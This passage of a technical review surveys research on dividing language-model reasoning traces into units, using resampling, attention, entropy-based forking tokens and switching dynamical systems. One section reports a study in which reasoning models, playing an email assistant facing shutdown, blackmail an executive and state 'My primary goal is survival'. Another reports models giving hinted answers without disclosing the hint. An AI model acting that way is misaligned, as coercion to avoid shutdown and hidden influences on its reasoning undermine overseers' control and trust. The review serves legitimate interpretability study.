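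Blocking attention in the 66666 trace reveals a chain of self-correction. Sentence 12, which expresses doubt about the answer of 20, is linked to sentence 43, where the model gets 19 by another method. Sentence 43 is linked to sentence 65, which poses the question of why the answers differ. Sentence 12 is also linked directly to sentence 66, which attributes the difference to leading zeros. These links cross several of the chunks in the table above.

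The weakness of the method is that the model was not trained on text with holes in its attention, so some of the measured effect may be a reaction to the odd input. Bogdan and colleagues accept this and check their results with resampling, which doesn't have the problem. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the scores with human-style annotations of links between steps and found that the scores predicted those links no better than how close the steps were to each other.

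### How well the methods agree

The case for sentences rests partly on different methods picking out the same ones. The slides by Macar and colleagues present this convergence as one of the main takeaways. The correlations in *Thought Anchors* are as follows:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How narrowly each head focuses, in one half of the problems and the other | .67 |
| Attention to each sentence, between pairs of the 16 most focused heads | .60 |
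| The same, between pairs of random heads | .45 |
| Receiver-head scores and resampling | .22 |
| Attention blocking and resampling | .20 |
| Receiver-head scores and attention blocking | .19 |

The first figure is fairly high, but it shows only that a head with narrowly focused attention on one set of problems tends to have it on another. It would be just as high if the sentences receiving the attention were unimportant. The second figure, for specialised heads, is only a little higher than the third. Random heads already agree at .45, probably because all heads respond to things like position.

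The last three rows compare different methods, which agree only weakly. A correlation of .20 means one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlation between blocking and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. That is reasonable, and the correlation rises to .34 for sentences fewer than five places apart, where direct effects should dominate. But noise can't fully explain the weak agreement. If half the variation in the resampling scores were noise, removing it would raise the correlation only from .20 to about .28.

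Blocking and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, and receiver-head scores and resampling in 18. The methods therefore partly agree, but a researcher who used one to find the most important sentence in a trace would often choose a different sentence from a researcher who used another. They also disagree about self-checking sentences as a category, which are among those that receiver heads attend to most but have low counterfactual importance.

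It is also unclear how far the emphasis on planning extends beyond mathematics. *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, the write-up of a five-day student project, applied the same methods to legal reasoning. The most important sentences there mostly recalled facts, and attention again correlated only weakly with causal importance. The study is small, but the result is plausible, since the answer to a legal question may depend on which rule the model remembers.

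### Ideas that come back

Models repeat themselves, so replacing an important sentence once may leave the answer unchanged. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues therefore delete the idea each time it returns. They resample from the sentence, search the new text for the closest match to the original, resample from that match if it is similar enough, and repeat. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes before its idea stops reappearing.

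They then define a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which uses the same KL divergence but counts only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears anywhere in the later text.

They tested this on a published scenario in which some models resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, and learns from the inbox that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at 5 pm. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

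Many of these traces contain statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," but these statements mattered very little. They disappeared after about one to four rounds of deletion, fewer than any other type of sentence, and their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that plan the blackmail scored higher. Under the ordinary measure, which doesn't use repeated deletion, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

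An idea can be spread over several places in a chain of thought, which matters for the choice of unit. If a plan appears at sentences 20, 35 and 60, and any one of them is enough to produce the blackmail, only deleting all three changes the outcome. The influence belongs to the three sentences together, and no segmentation into consecutive stretches can represent that unless a single stretch runs from sentence 20 to sentence 60.

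The stricter score is probably too high for planning sentences. A trace that ends in blackmail nearly always contains a sentence that plans it, so keeping only the continuations without such a sentence removes most of the blackmail, whether or not the sentence caused it. The result for self-preservation statements is more reliable, because continuations without them still ended in blackmail about as often.

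Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of a change depends on where the new sentence comes from. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail traces. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The pattern was less clear in mathematics, where the model continued regardless after 32% of its own resampled sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones.

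This complicates testing a unit by replacing it. If "But is that ethical?" has a large effect when the model produces it but none when a researcher types it, its words can't be the whole cause. The context that made the model likely to write it, or the exact phrasing that fits that context, must also contribute.

### Hints with no pivot

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* poses the most serious difficulty for the sentence view. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

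They then tested which part of the trace carried the hint's influence. They placed the first sentence of the hinted trace after the same question without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. If one sentence carried the bias, the model would give the hinted answer much more often once that sentence was included.

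The rate usually rose gradually as more of the trace was included, and Macar and colleagues summarise the result in their slides as "no single pivot point". They report that the curves for individual traces mostly rise gradually too, which matters because averaging over 40 traces could have hidden jumps that occur in different places. They describe the reasoning as "nudged", because the hint seems to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to stop and check. For example, the word "Wait" appears 30% less often in hinted traces.

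Scoring each sentence separately can miss a gradual change. Suppose, for example, that a trace has 50 sentences and each raises the chance of the hinted answer by one percentage point, from 20% at the start to 70% at the end. The KL divergence for a typical sentence is about 0.0002 nats, and all 50 add up to about 0.01. The divergence between the start and the end is about 0.53, roughly fifty times that sum. A researcher who looked only at single sentences would conclude that nothing in the trace mattered. Each one-point change would also be too small to detect with 100 continuations, since an estimate near 50% would have a standard error of five points.

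Larger units would not solve the problem. If the bias builds up steadily, a paragraph of ten sentences will have about twice the effect of a paragraph of five, wherever the paragraph breaks fall. Any segmentation will then produce units whose measurable effects mostly reflect their length. Influence can be assigned to separate units only if the bias changes a lot in some places and little in others.

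A lot happens at sentence 13 of the 66666 trace, so neither account holds in every case. Because both experiments used the same model, the difference probably comes from the task. A mathematics problem may have one method that works and one that fails, and choosing between them is a single event. A choice between four plausible answers can depend on how the model weighs many pieces of evidence, and a hint can slightly change the weight of each.

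In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. The researchers grouped the sentences from its traces by meaning and measured how much each group changed the chance of a "yes". They again found many small effects, the largest about six or seven percentage points. For one résumé, the group represented by "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance by 7.5 points.

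The appendix also shows that the sentence splitting was crude. One group, represented by "He has a B.", raised the chance of a "yes" by 2.0 points. This is presumably the start of a sentence about a bachelor's degree, cut off at the abbreviation. Another group, represented by "Manager.", raised it by 3.1 points. These effects are as large as those of many complete sentences. The effect of "Okay, let's see", which has no content, ranges from −1.6 to +2.0 points depending on the résumé, so effects of this size may be mostly noise. Either way, even accidental fragments have measurable effects, so a measurable effect doesn't show that a unit's boundaries are in the right place.

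### A cheaper score for units of any size

Resampling takes too much compute for routine use. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose a method called AttriCoT in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It needs less compute and lets the user choose the units, which can be clauses, sentences, paragraphs or anything else, and can include parts of the question.

AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and runs the model once over the remaining text, without generating anything new. For each later unit, it records the average log probability of the tokens, which shows how strongly the model still expects the text it originally wrote. It then fits a linear model for each unit *t*:

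Sₜ ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜ · I(xₛ) + Σ βₖₜ · I(yₖ)

Sₜ is the average log probability of unit *t*. I(xₛ) is 1 if part *s* of the question is present and 0 if it is missing, and I(yₖ) is defined the same way for earlier unit *k* of the trace. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, and γ is a constant. In the simplest version, which removes one unit at a time, βₖₜ is the drop in Sₜ when unit *k* is missing. If removing "Each digit stands for four bits" lowered the average log probability of "The answer is 19." from −0.2 to −0.5, the score would be 0.3.

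The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units. For a trace of 144 sentences, about 150 runs give scores for every pair of units, whereas resampling requires 14,400 complete continuations.

Wei and colleagues tested the scores by removing the units ranked most important for a later unit, up to a fifth of all earlier units, and measuring how far the later unit's log probability fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. AttriCoT did better than the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. For one model on school mathematics, it scored 231, against 196 for masking and at most 136 for asking a language model to rank the units. The test somewhat favors AttriCoT, though, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates, while the masking method estimates changes in the whole distribution of possible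 tokens.

The method is also narrower than resampling. It measures whether the exact words of the original trace remain likely, and that can change even when the answer doesn't. Without "Wait, the first digit is a 6", the phrase "the leading digit needs only three bits" might become less likely, yet the model could still reach 19 in other words. Repeated ideas are a problem for this method too, because removing one of two copies may have little effect. A version that also removes random pairs of units improved the score only from 231 to 232.

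On average, a unit's influence on later ones was roughly constant through the middle of a trace and changed mainly near the beginning and end. Reliance on the question changed more slowly. It was high at first, fell, and rose again somewhere between the middle of the trace and about four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models are then checking a provisional answer against the question, but they have not confirmed this. If they are right, the pattern spans long stretches of text and can't be seen in any single sentence.

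### No rival unit has taken the same tests

None of these experiments compares sentences with another unit. The appendices of *Thought Anchors* vary the model, the number of disabled heads and how importance is calculated, but they always use sentences. The appendices of *Thought Branches* add mathematical problems, random insertion positions and other ways of choosing what to insert, also using only sentences. AttriCoT could score clauses and paragraphs in the same trace, but the main experiments by Wei and colleagues compare attribution methods, not unit sizes. The 66666 case study comes closest because it uses chunks, but the researchers built those chunks from sentences.

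The findings about particular sentences don't depend on such a comparison, but it is still unknown whether dividing the reasoning differently would have shown the same effects as clearly.

To test whether sentence boundaries are special, researchers could cut the same traces at clauses, sentences, blank lines and random points, and resample from every cut. This would be simple but take a lot of compute. Longer units tend to have larger effects, so the random pieces would need to match the sentences in length. If sentence boundaries are special, the changes in the answer should be concentrated in fewer units when the cuts follow sentences than when they are random. If the results are similar for both, sentences are only a convenient way to sample a trace.

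Resampling inside a sentence would also help show where the answer shifts. Sentence 13 begins with "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate" and only later mentions decimal. The answer might shift right after "Alternatively", when the model has turned away from its old method, or only at "decimal", when it has picked a new one. In both cases the shift would happen inside the sentence, and resampling only between sentences can't pinpoint it.

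## Units that begin at decision points

In sentence 13 of the 66666 trace, the model can either keep the old method or try a new one. Some researchers think a new unit starts at any point like this, where the model has several plausible ways to continue, regardless of punctuation. The text up to the next such point mostly follows from the option the model took.

### Entropy and confidence

Researchers measure how open a choice is in two ways. The entropy of the next token is

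Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at position *t*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Confidence is simply the probability of the token that the software drew. Both come from the model's output probabilities, so they require no new continuations and no access to hidden states.

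With invented probabilities, three positions in the short trace might look like this:

| Token written | Options | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4", after "5 ×" | "4" 0.99, "3" 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| "Wait", after "= 20." | "So" 0.4, "The" 0.3, "Wait" 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.30 |
| "needs", after "the leading digit" | "needs" 0.5, "takes" 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

An entropy threshold of 1 puts a boundary only at "Wait", where most readers would want one. A threshold of 0.67 adds another at "needs", although the model is only choosing between two verbs. Published studies have used both values.

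Entropy and confidence can give different boundaries. Suppose the model gives "So" 95%, "The" 3% and "Wait" 2%, and then samples "Wait". The entropy is only 0.23, too low to mark a boundary, but the confidence is 0.02, low enough to mark one under almost any confidence threshold.

### Forking tokens

The idea goes back to *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that replacing any one of a few individual tokens, called forking tokens, leads to a very different outcome. The paper defines these tokens by their effect on the final answer, not by entropy.

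They tested this on GPT-3.5 with 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every token of an answer, they generated 30 continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They weighted the results by probability to get a distribution of final answers at each position, then located the forks with change-point detection, which finds abrupt shifts in a series. This took about a million tokens per answer.

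For one question, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia" in the middle of a sentence. After that, it almost always answered Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Other forks were harder to explain. In one mathematics problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis for a remark that the solution didn't need.

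At least one change point appeared in 63% of answers on a letter-puzzle task, 43% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 27% on the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K and none on a coin-flip task. In most of the remaining answers, the model favoured one outcome throughout. If new units begin only at change points, many traces would be a single unit.

A large fork requires an uncertain token. The answer distribution before a token is an average over all the tokens the model might write, weighted by their probabilities, so writing a token of probability *p* can change the chance of any answer by at most 1 − *p*. For a token with 99% confidence, that is one percentage point. An uncertain token doesn't always produce a fork, because an even choice between "needs" and "takes" may not affect the answer. A hundred tokens at 99% confidence could also add up to a large change in the answer probabilities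 without any fork, much like the gradual drift that Macar and colleagues found with misleading hints.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with far more sampling, generating 200 continuations per plausible token on 100 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 per token on two of them. Most of the small fluctuations were sampling noise. The remaining pattern was long stretches where the answer distribution was flat or drifted slowly, separated by sharp changes at a few tokens. This is good evidence that some traces have boundaries of this kind.

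However, the token-by-token results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. The reasoning model in the study was resampled only once per sentence, so we can't tell whether its forks fall inside sentences. In the Llama data, resampling every 32 tokens or more effectively missed the forks. Many sentences in reasoning traces are about that long, so sentence-level resampling may often misplace a fork.

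Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, defined "forking tokens" by their entropy, which takes less compute than the earlier definition. They measured more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and the top fifth, which they called forking tokens, were above 0.672. Typical forking tokens are "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while the tokens with the lowest entropy are mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas.

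They then trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, but updated them only on the forking tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME than it did when updated on all tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the high-entropy positions were the same before and after training.

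High-entropy tokens therefore matter for learning, and their positions are fairly stable. But a fifth of all tokens is far too many boundaries for most purposes. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* would have nearly six times as many boundaries as sentences. The term "decision points" is still used, though, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines them as positions where entropy exceeds a threshold.

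### AdaptiveStep

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, used confidence to split traces into steps. They wanted to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace and not only the final answer. Their method has four stages:

1. Sample 30 responses to each training problem and record the confidence of every token.
2. Set the threshold so that 2% of tokens fall below it, and cut the responses at those tokens.
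3. Generate eight continuations from the end of each piece. Label the piece 1 if any of them reaches the right answer and 0 if none does.
4. Train the reward model to predict the labels.

The uncertain token goes at the end of a piece. In the short trace, "Wait" would close the piece containing "5 × 4 = 20", and the next piece would start with ", the first digit is a 6". This split suits grading because the label then reflects the choice the model has just made, though no reader would divide the text there. Liu and colleagues take the 2% figure from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they cite for the share of human thinking that is deep. It isn't clear why that share would apply to a language model. At 2%, a 70-token trace would get one or two cuts on average.

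In a test, the reward model guided generation by choosing among the most likely tokens whenever the generating model's confidence in its top token fell below the threshold.

| Test | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset (programming) | 26.3% | 28.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.2% | 19.9% |

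Two earlier reward models, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, lowered the GSM8K score to 75.7% and 75.1%, and raised the MATH500 score to 27.6% and 27.8%. Liu and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of many candidate answers. The stronger version of their own reward model came first in three of four mathematics comparisons. The version built on the weaker Mistral model scored 85.8% on GSM8K, slightly below Math-Shepherd's 86.5%.

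Building the training data took over 30% less work than for the two earlier models, ER-PRM and Math-Shepherd. Some of that reduction is unrelated to where the cuts fall, since ER-PRM ran 16 continuations per step and Math-Shepherd used several models to generate its data. In programming, the cuts clearly reduce the work, because an average solution has 5.7 pieces but 14.4 lines.

These results don't show that low-confidence cuts are better than others, because the reward models also differ in their training data. When the reward models scored candidates at five random positions instead of the low-confidence ones, accuracy went from 90.5% to 90.2% for one model and from 85.8% to 87.0% for the other. This is some reason to doubt that low-confidence tokens are the natural ends of steps, because if they were, random positions should have done clearly worse. Liu and colleagues take the result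 as a sign that their model generalises well to new positions, which may also be true.

They report what kinds of token their cuts fall on, for mathematical responses by two models:

| Token type | Mistral: all tokens | Mistral: cuts | Llama: all tokens | Llama: cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Punctuation | 26.9% | 4.6% | 28.4% | 14.9% |
| Conjunction | 20.5% | 29.0% | 21.0% | 23.5% |
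| Formula | 3.9% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 20.2% |

Cuts are rare at punctuation and about five times as common in formulas as chance would predict. At line breaks, Mistral has fewer cuts than expected and Llama has more. But the table doesn't show how often cuts fall at the start of a sentence. In the short trace, "Wait" comes right after a full stop but would not count as punctuation. The cuts in formulas are better evidence that many boundaries fall inside sentences.

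In programming, 80% of the cuts fall in comments, mostly comments that plan the next lines. Liu and colleagues write that comments make up only 19% of the tokens, but in their detailed counts, comments are about 20% of the lines and 74% of the tokens. If the detailed counts are right, cuts are only slightly more common in comments than in code of the same length.

Later systems mostly use entropy. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, start a new step where entropy exceeds 1, ignoring brackets and similar symbols, and continue from each of the two most likely tokens. Their reward model judged solutions to MATH problems correctly 88.4% of the time. It was trained on 1.5% as much step-level data as a leading rival, which scored 87.8%. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, cut each response at its five highest entropy peaks, at least ten tokens apart, and report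 that training worked better than with random or evenly spaced cuts. Because PRPO fixes the number of cuts in advance, it can't show how many units a trace has.

### Chunks in the attention pattern

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, looked for units of reasoning inside the model, mainly using Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K problems. For each attention head, they calculated how far back it attends on average. They called the 30% of heads with the shortest distances local and the 30% with the longest distances global, then averaged the attention weights within each group.

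On a plot of which tokens attend to which, the local heads produce a sawtooth pattern. Within a stock phrase such as "by the way", each token attends almost entirely to its nearest neighbours. At the start of the next phrase, attention reaches further back, and then it contracts again. Li and colleagues measure this with the windowed average attention distance (WAAD):

WAADₜ = Σₛ Lₜₛ · min(t − s, W)

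Lₜₛ is the average attention from token *t* to token *s* in the local heads, and W caps the distance at 10 tokens. If 80% of the attention from "way" goes to "the", one token back, and 20% goes to "by", two tokens back, the WAAD of "way" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. For the first token of a new phrase, half the attention might go to a token two places back and half to one thirty places back, which counts as ten. Its WAAD would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and peaks in WAAD mark the starts of chunks.

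Their other measure, future attention influence (FAI), uses the global heads:

FAIₛ = (1/|T|) Σₜ Gₜₛ

Gₜₛ is the average attention from a later token *t* to token *s*, and T is the set of later tokens included. In the training experiments, T covers the tokens from 10 to 100 positions after *s*. The tokens with the highest FAI, called anchors, are often the same ones that receiver heads pick out.

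Together, the two measures suggest a pattern that Li and colleagues call a preplan-and-anchor rhythm. The model attends to earlier text as it generates an introductory "preplan" token, and an anchor token appears at the same position or just after it. In "The answer is 19.", "The" might be the preplan token and "answer" the anchor.

FAI peaks coincide with or immediately follow WAAD peaks more often than chance would predict, but not consistently. In 70 problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks did so, compared with 36.9% after shuffling, so nearly half of the anchors had no paired preplan token. If "immediately" means the next token, the shuffled figure suggests that there is a WAAD peak every five or six tokens, which makes the chunks closer in length to a phrase than to a step. The pattern also appears in Llama3.1-8B (40.2% against 30.0%) and on general question answering (49.0% against 36.9%).

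WAAD peaks, where chunks start, have an average entropy of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for all tokens, so chunk starts and uncertainty are related. But an average of 0.36 means that at most 36% of the peaks can reach an entropy of 1, so most chunk starts would not be boundaries under Cao and colleagues' method.

### Changing the anchors

To test whether anchors matter, Li and colleagues replaced tokens in the same number of problems. At positions with high and low FAI, they forced the model to write each of its most likely tokens and let it continue. They measured the overlap between the new and original continuations by dividing the number of content words in both by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.534 after high-FAI changes and 0.631 after low-FAI changes. The high-FAI changes caused greater divergence in 87.14% of trials.

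In one problem, the model had to calculate how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days. It began by writing "To determine how much". When the researchers replaced "much" with "many", the model calculated how many packs Terry needed instead of the price per yogurt, but still reached $75. When they replaced it with "long", the model answered a different question and got 20 days. Replacing the low-FAI token "over" with "in" left the rest of the response unchanged.

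This shows that FAI can find influential tokens, but "much" is influential because it helps state the question, before any reasoning has started. Li and colleagues also don't report matching the two groups for position or for how different the replacement words were. The experiment tests the anchors but not the chunk boundaries, since it doesn't compare WAAD peaks with other positions.

Their reinforcement learning experiments do use both measures. They multiplied the training signal by 1.5 at selected tokens and compared several ways of selecting them. Countdown is a puzzle where the solver combines four numbers to reach a target. The mathematics column averages five benchmarks.

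| Tokens with a stronger signal | Countdown, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Chunk starts | 59.9 | 41.3 |
| Anchors | 60.4 | 42.1 |
| Both, with credit shared between them | 63.1 | 43.2 |

Attention seems to carry useful information that entropy misses. The gains are weaker evidence about units, because anchors alone do slightly better than chunk starts, and anchors are not boundaries. The method also selects 40% of tokens, far more than the number of steps anyone would mark. Li and colleagues present the rhythm as a regularity useful for training, not as a complete theory of reasoning.

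They also found that commas, full stops and line breaks attract extra attention across many layers and heads, and they suggest that the model gathers earlier information there. If so, some of the structure in the attention pattern may come only from punctuation, and their analysis doesn't separate that part from the rest.

### Choices of wording

The main objection to entropy is that it can be high when only the wording is uncertain, not what to do next. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability between them even though the choice doesn't matter. The researchers therefore use entropy only to find candidate tokens. They replace each candidate with likely alternatives, generate continuations, and keep the position only if enough of them end in a different answer. This would probably remove "needs" from the short trace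 and might keep "Wait". The test returns to the original definition of a forking token and requires some of the same computation.

Other researchers filter by wording. *ARES* (2025) counts a high-entropy token only if it is on a list of words that a GPT model classified as relevant to reasoning. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) combines markers in the text with high-entropy tokens, on the grounds that the first tokens of a step have the highest entropy. Both approaches rely on the surface cues that decision points were supposed to replace.

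In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most tokens in these phrases had high entropy, but most high-entropy tokens appeared elsewhere. Like the stock openings in ReasonOps, these phrases miss some plans, so the true overlap is probably somewhat larger. Even so, an entropy threshold alone seems to produce mostly false boundaries when used to find changes of plan.

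Entropy can also miss a real change. If the model has already detected its mistake by the time it writes "20.", it may be almost certain to write "Wait" next. Entropy would then be close to zero, and the answer distribution would hardly move, because a token that was already nearly certain can't shift it far. Neither method would put a boundary at "Wait", where the text changes direction. The change would have happened earlier, and locating it requires looking at the model's hidden states.

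## Discrete phases or continuous movement

Researchers have tracked activations across whole traces to look for changes of this kind, and they disagree about how the activations change. Some think the activations follow one pattern for several sentences and then switch to another, which would divide a trace into a few phases with real boundaries. Others think the activations drift in a way that no short list of separate patterns can describe, and that researchers impose the boundaries themselves. This drift is "continuous" only in a loose sense, because a model computes new activations at every token, so they always change in small jumps.

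The main studies on both sides fit the same kind of model, a switching linear dynamical system.

### How a switching system works

The system predicts the next activations from the current ones:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + b + noise

Here z(t) is a compressed version of the hidden state at step *t*, which is usually the end of a sentence. The matrix A and the vector b determine where the activations tend to go next. A plain linear system uses the same A and b throughout. A switching system has several pairs, and the current *regime* determines which pair applies. The regime is unobserved and changes at random, usually with a high chance of staying the same from one step to the next. A phase is a run of steps in the same regime, and a boundary is a switch between regimes. If the chance of staying in the same regime is 0.8, a phase lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps on average.

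Suppose that z is a single number and there are two regimes. While the model calculates, z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + 5, which pulls z towards 10. While it corrects itself, z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t), which pulls z towards 0. Three steps of calculation and three of correction, without noise, would look like this:

| Current z | Next z | Prediction if calculating | Prediction if correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
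| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 3.75 |
| 8.75 | 4.38 | 9.38 | 4.38 |
| 4.38 | 2.19 | 7.19 | 2.19 |
| 2.19 | 1.09 | 6.09 | 1.09 |

A researcher observes only the values of z. The fitting algorithm starts with a guess of the regime at each step, estimates A and b from those guesses, uses the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. The two predictions are always 5 apart, so if the noise is typically about 0.5, the switch in the fourth row is obvious. If the noise is about 5, a single step is weak evidence of the regime, and the algorithm has to rely on several steps in a row and on the assumption that regimes persist.

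After the switch, z takes several steps to get close to 0. Because a discrete switch can produce a fairly smooth path like this, researchers fit a model rather than just looking for large jumps.

A smooth process can also look like switching. For example, the single rule z(t+1) = 1.5 z(t) − 0.05 z(t)² has no separate regimes. Starting from 0.5, z rises to about 2 in four steps and to about 8.6 in the next six, then levels off near 10. One straight line describes the rule badly, but two describe it quite well, with slopes of about 1.4 at low z and 0.6 at high z. A switching system would therefore fit these data better than a plain linear one and would divide the path into two long phases, though those phases would only approximate a curve.

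### Four regimes in short traces

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a switching system to about 9,800 traces from eight models. They recorded the final-layer hidden state at each sentence boundary and reduced it to 40 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. These 40 directions account for about half of the variance.

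Carson and Reisizadeh chose sentences as their unit because activations move much further from one sentence to the next than from one token to the next. They describe the difference as orders of magnitude and take it as a sign that sentences capture shifts in meaning. But a sentence contains many tokens, so even steady drift would produce a larger jump across a sentence than across a token. The size of the difference is also puzzling, because a sentence jump can't exceed the sum of the token jumps inside it. With 25-token sentences, the average ratio can be at most 25, so either the sentences were very long or the two kinds of jump were scaled or filtered differently. Carson and Reisizadeh did discard small sentence jumps as "jitter", which would also remove stretches where the activations barely changed.

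Their evidence for regimes comes from the errors of a plain linear system, whose predictions accounted for 51% of the variance in the next sentence's activations (an R² of 0.51). The errors formed several humps, whereas they should form only one if a single linear rule with simple noise were enough. Standard criteria for choosing the number of groups pointed to four, which Carson and Reisizadeh interpret as phases such as breaking a problem down, exploring, and putting together an answer. A switching system with four regimes raised the R² to 0.68.

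They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| System | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all directions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| One regime, all directions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each with a constant shift (no A) | 0.35 |

Adding regimes raises the score by about 0.16 both in this comparison, where the full system scores 0.74, and elsewhere in the paper, where it scores 0.68. In the last row, the system predicts from the regime alone, without the current activations, and does worse than a single linear rule. Regimes improve the prediction, but most of the predictive power comes from the current activations.

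The several humps in the errors suggest discrete phases, but a curved rule can also produce them if the activations spend more time in some places than in others. The traces were also very short, with about 40,000 transitions across 9,800 traces, or roughly four per trace. That leaves little room for a phase lasting several sentences. The models were mostly ordinary chat models from before reasoning training became common.

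A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts into traces of about 50 sentences and measured how strongly the model endorsed the misinformation at each step. The scores clustered near 0 and 1 and moved sharply between them. For Llama-2-70B, a system with three regimes predicted the next activations with an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for a GRU, a recurrent neural network that has no discrete regimes and can learn smooth curves. The first experiment had no such comparison. However, the sharp moves followed the inserted prompts, so they may be weak evidence about whether reasoning divides into phases when nobody interrupts it.

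### Regimes that last for several sentences

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for phases in reasoning models. It compares four base models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained for reasoning, on problems from GSM8K, MATH-500, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

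They split traces into sentences at punctuation and kept the hidden state of each sentence's last token. They then compressed these states with a contrastive encoder, a small network trained to give similar vectors to neighbouring sentences and different vectors to sentences that are far apart or from other problems. Finally, they fitted a switching system to the sequence of compressed states and chose the number of regimes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

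Each cell below gives the base model's value and then the reasoning model's, both averaged over the four datasets. The number of regimes is an effective number, meaning that rarely used regimes add less to it.

| Model | Regimes in use | Chance of staying | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 / 5.30 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.39 / 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | 4.60 / 4.65 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.48 / 0.60 |
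| Qwen 14B | 3.00 / 5.80 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.25 / 5.59 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.60 |

The reasoning models use roughly five regimes, and an average phase lasts about five sentences, close to the chunks of 4 to 14 sentences in the 66666 trace. But there is a lot of variation around these averages. The 14B reasoning model uses 3.0 regimes on competition mathematics and 7.4 on simple word problems. If regimes were kinds of reasoning that harder problems call for, one would expect the opposite. Reasoning models also tend to write longer traces, and BIC selects more regimes when there are more sentences, because the evidence for an extra regime grows faster than the penalty.

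Harrasse and colleagues call the last column their most consistent result because it rises in all four pairs. It measures how far the chances of moving between regimes are from an even split. But with five regimes and a 0.8 chance of staying, this distance is 0.8 − 1/5 = 0.6 whichever regimes the model moves to when it leaves. The same subtraction comes within about 0.02 of every figure in the column. The measure therefore adds almost nothing to the first two columns, and it can't show whether the regimes follow a meaningful order.

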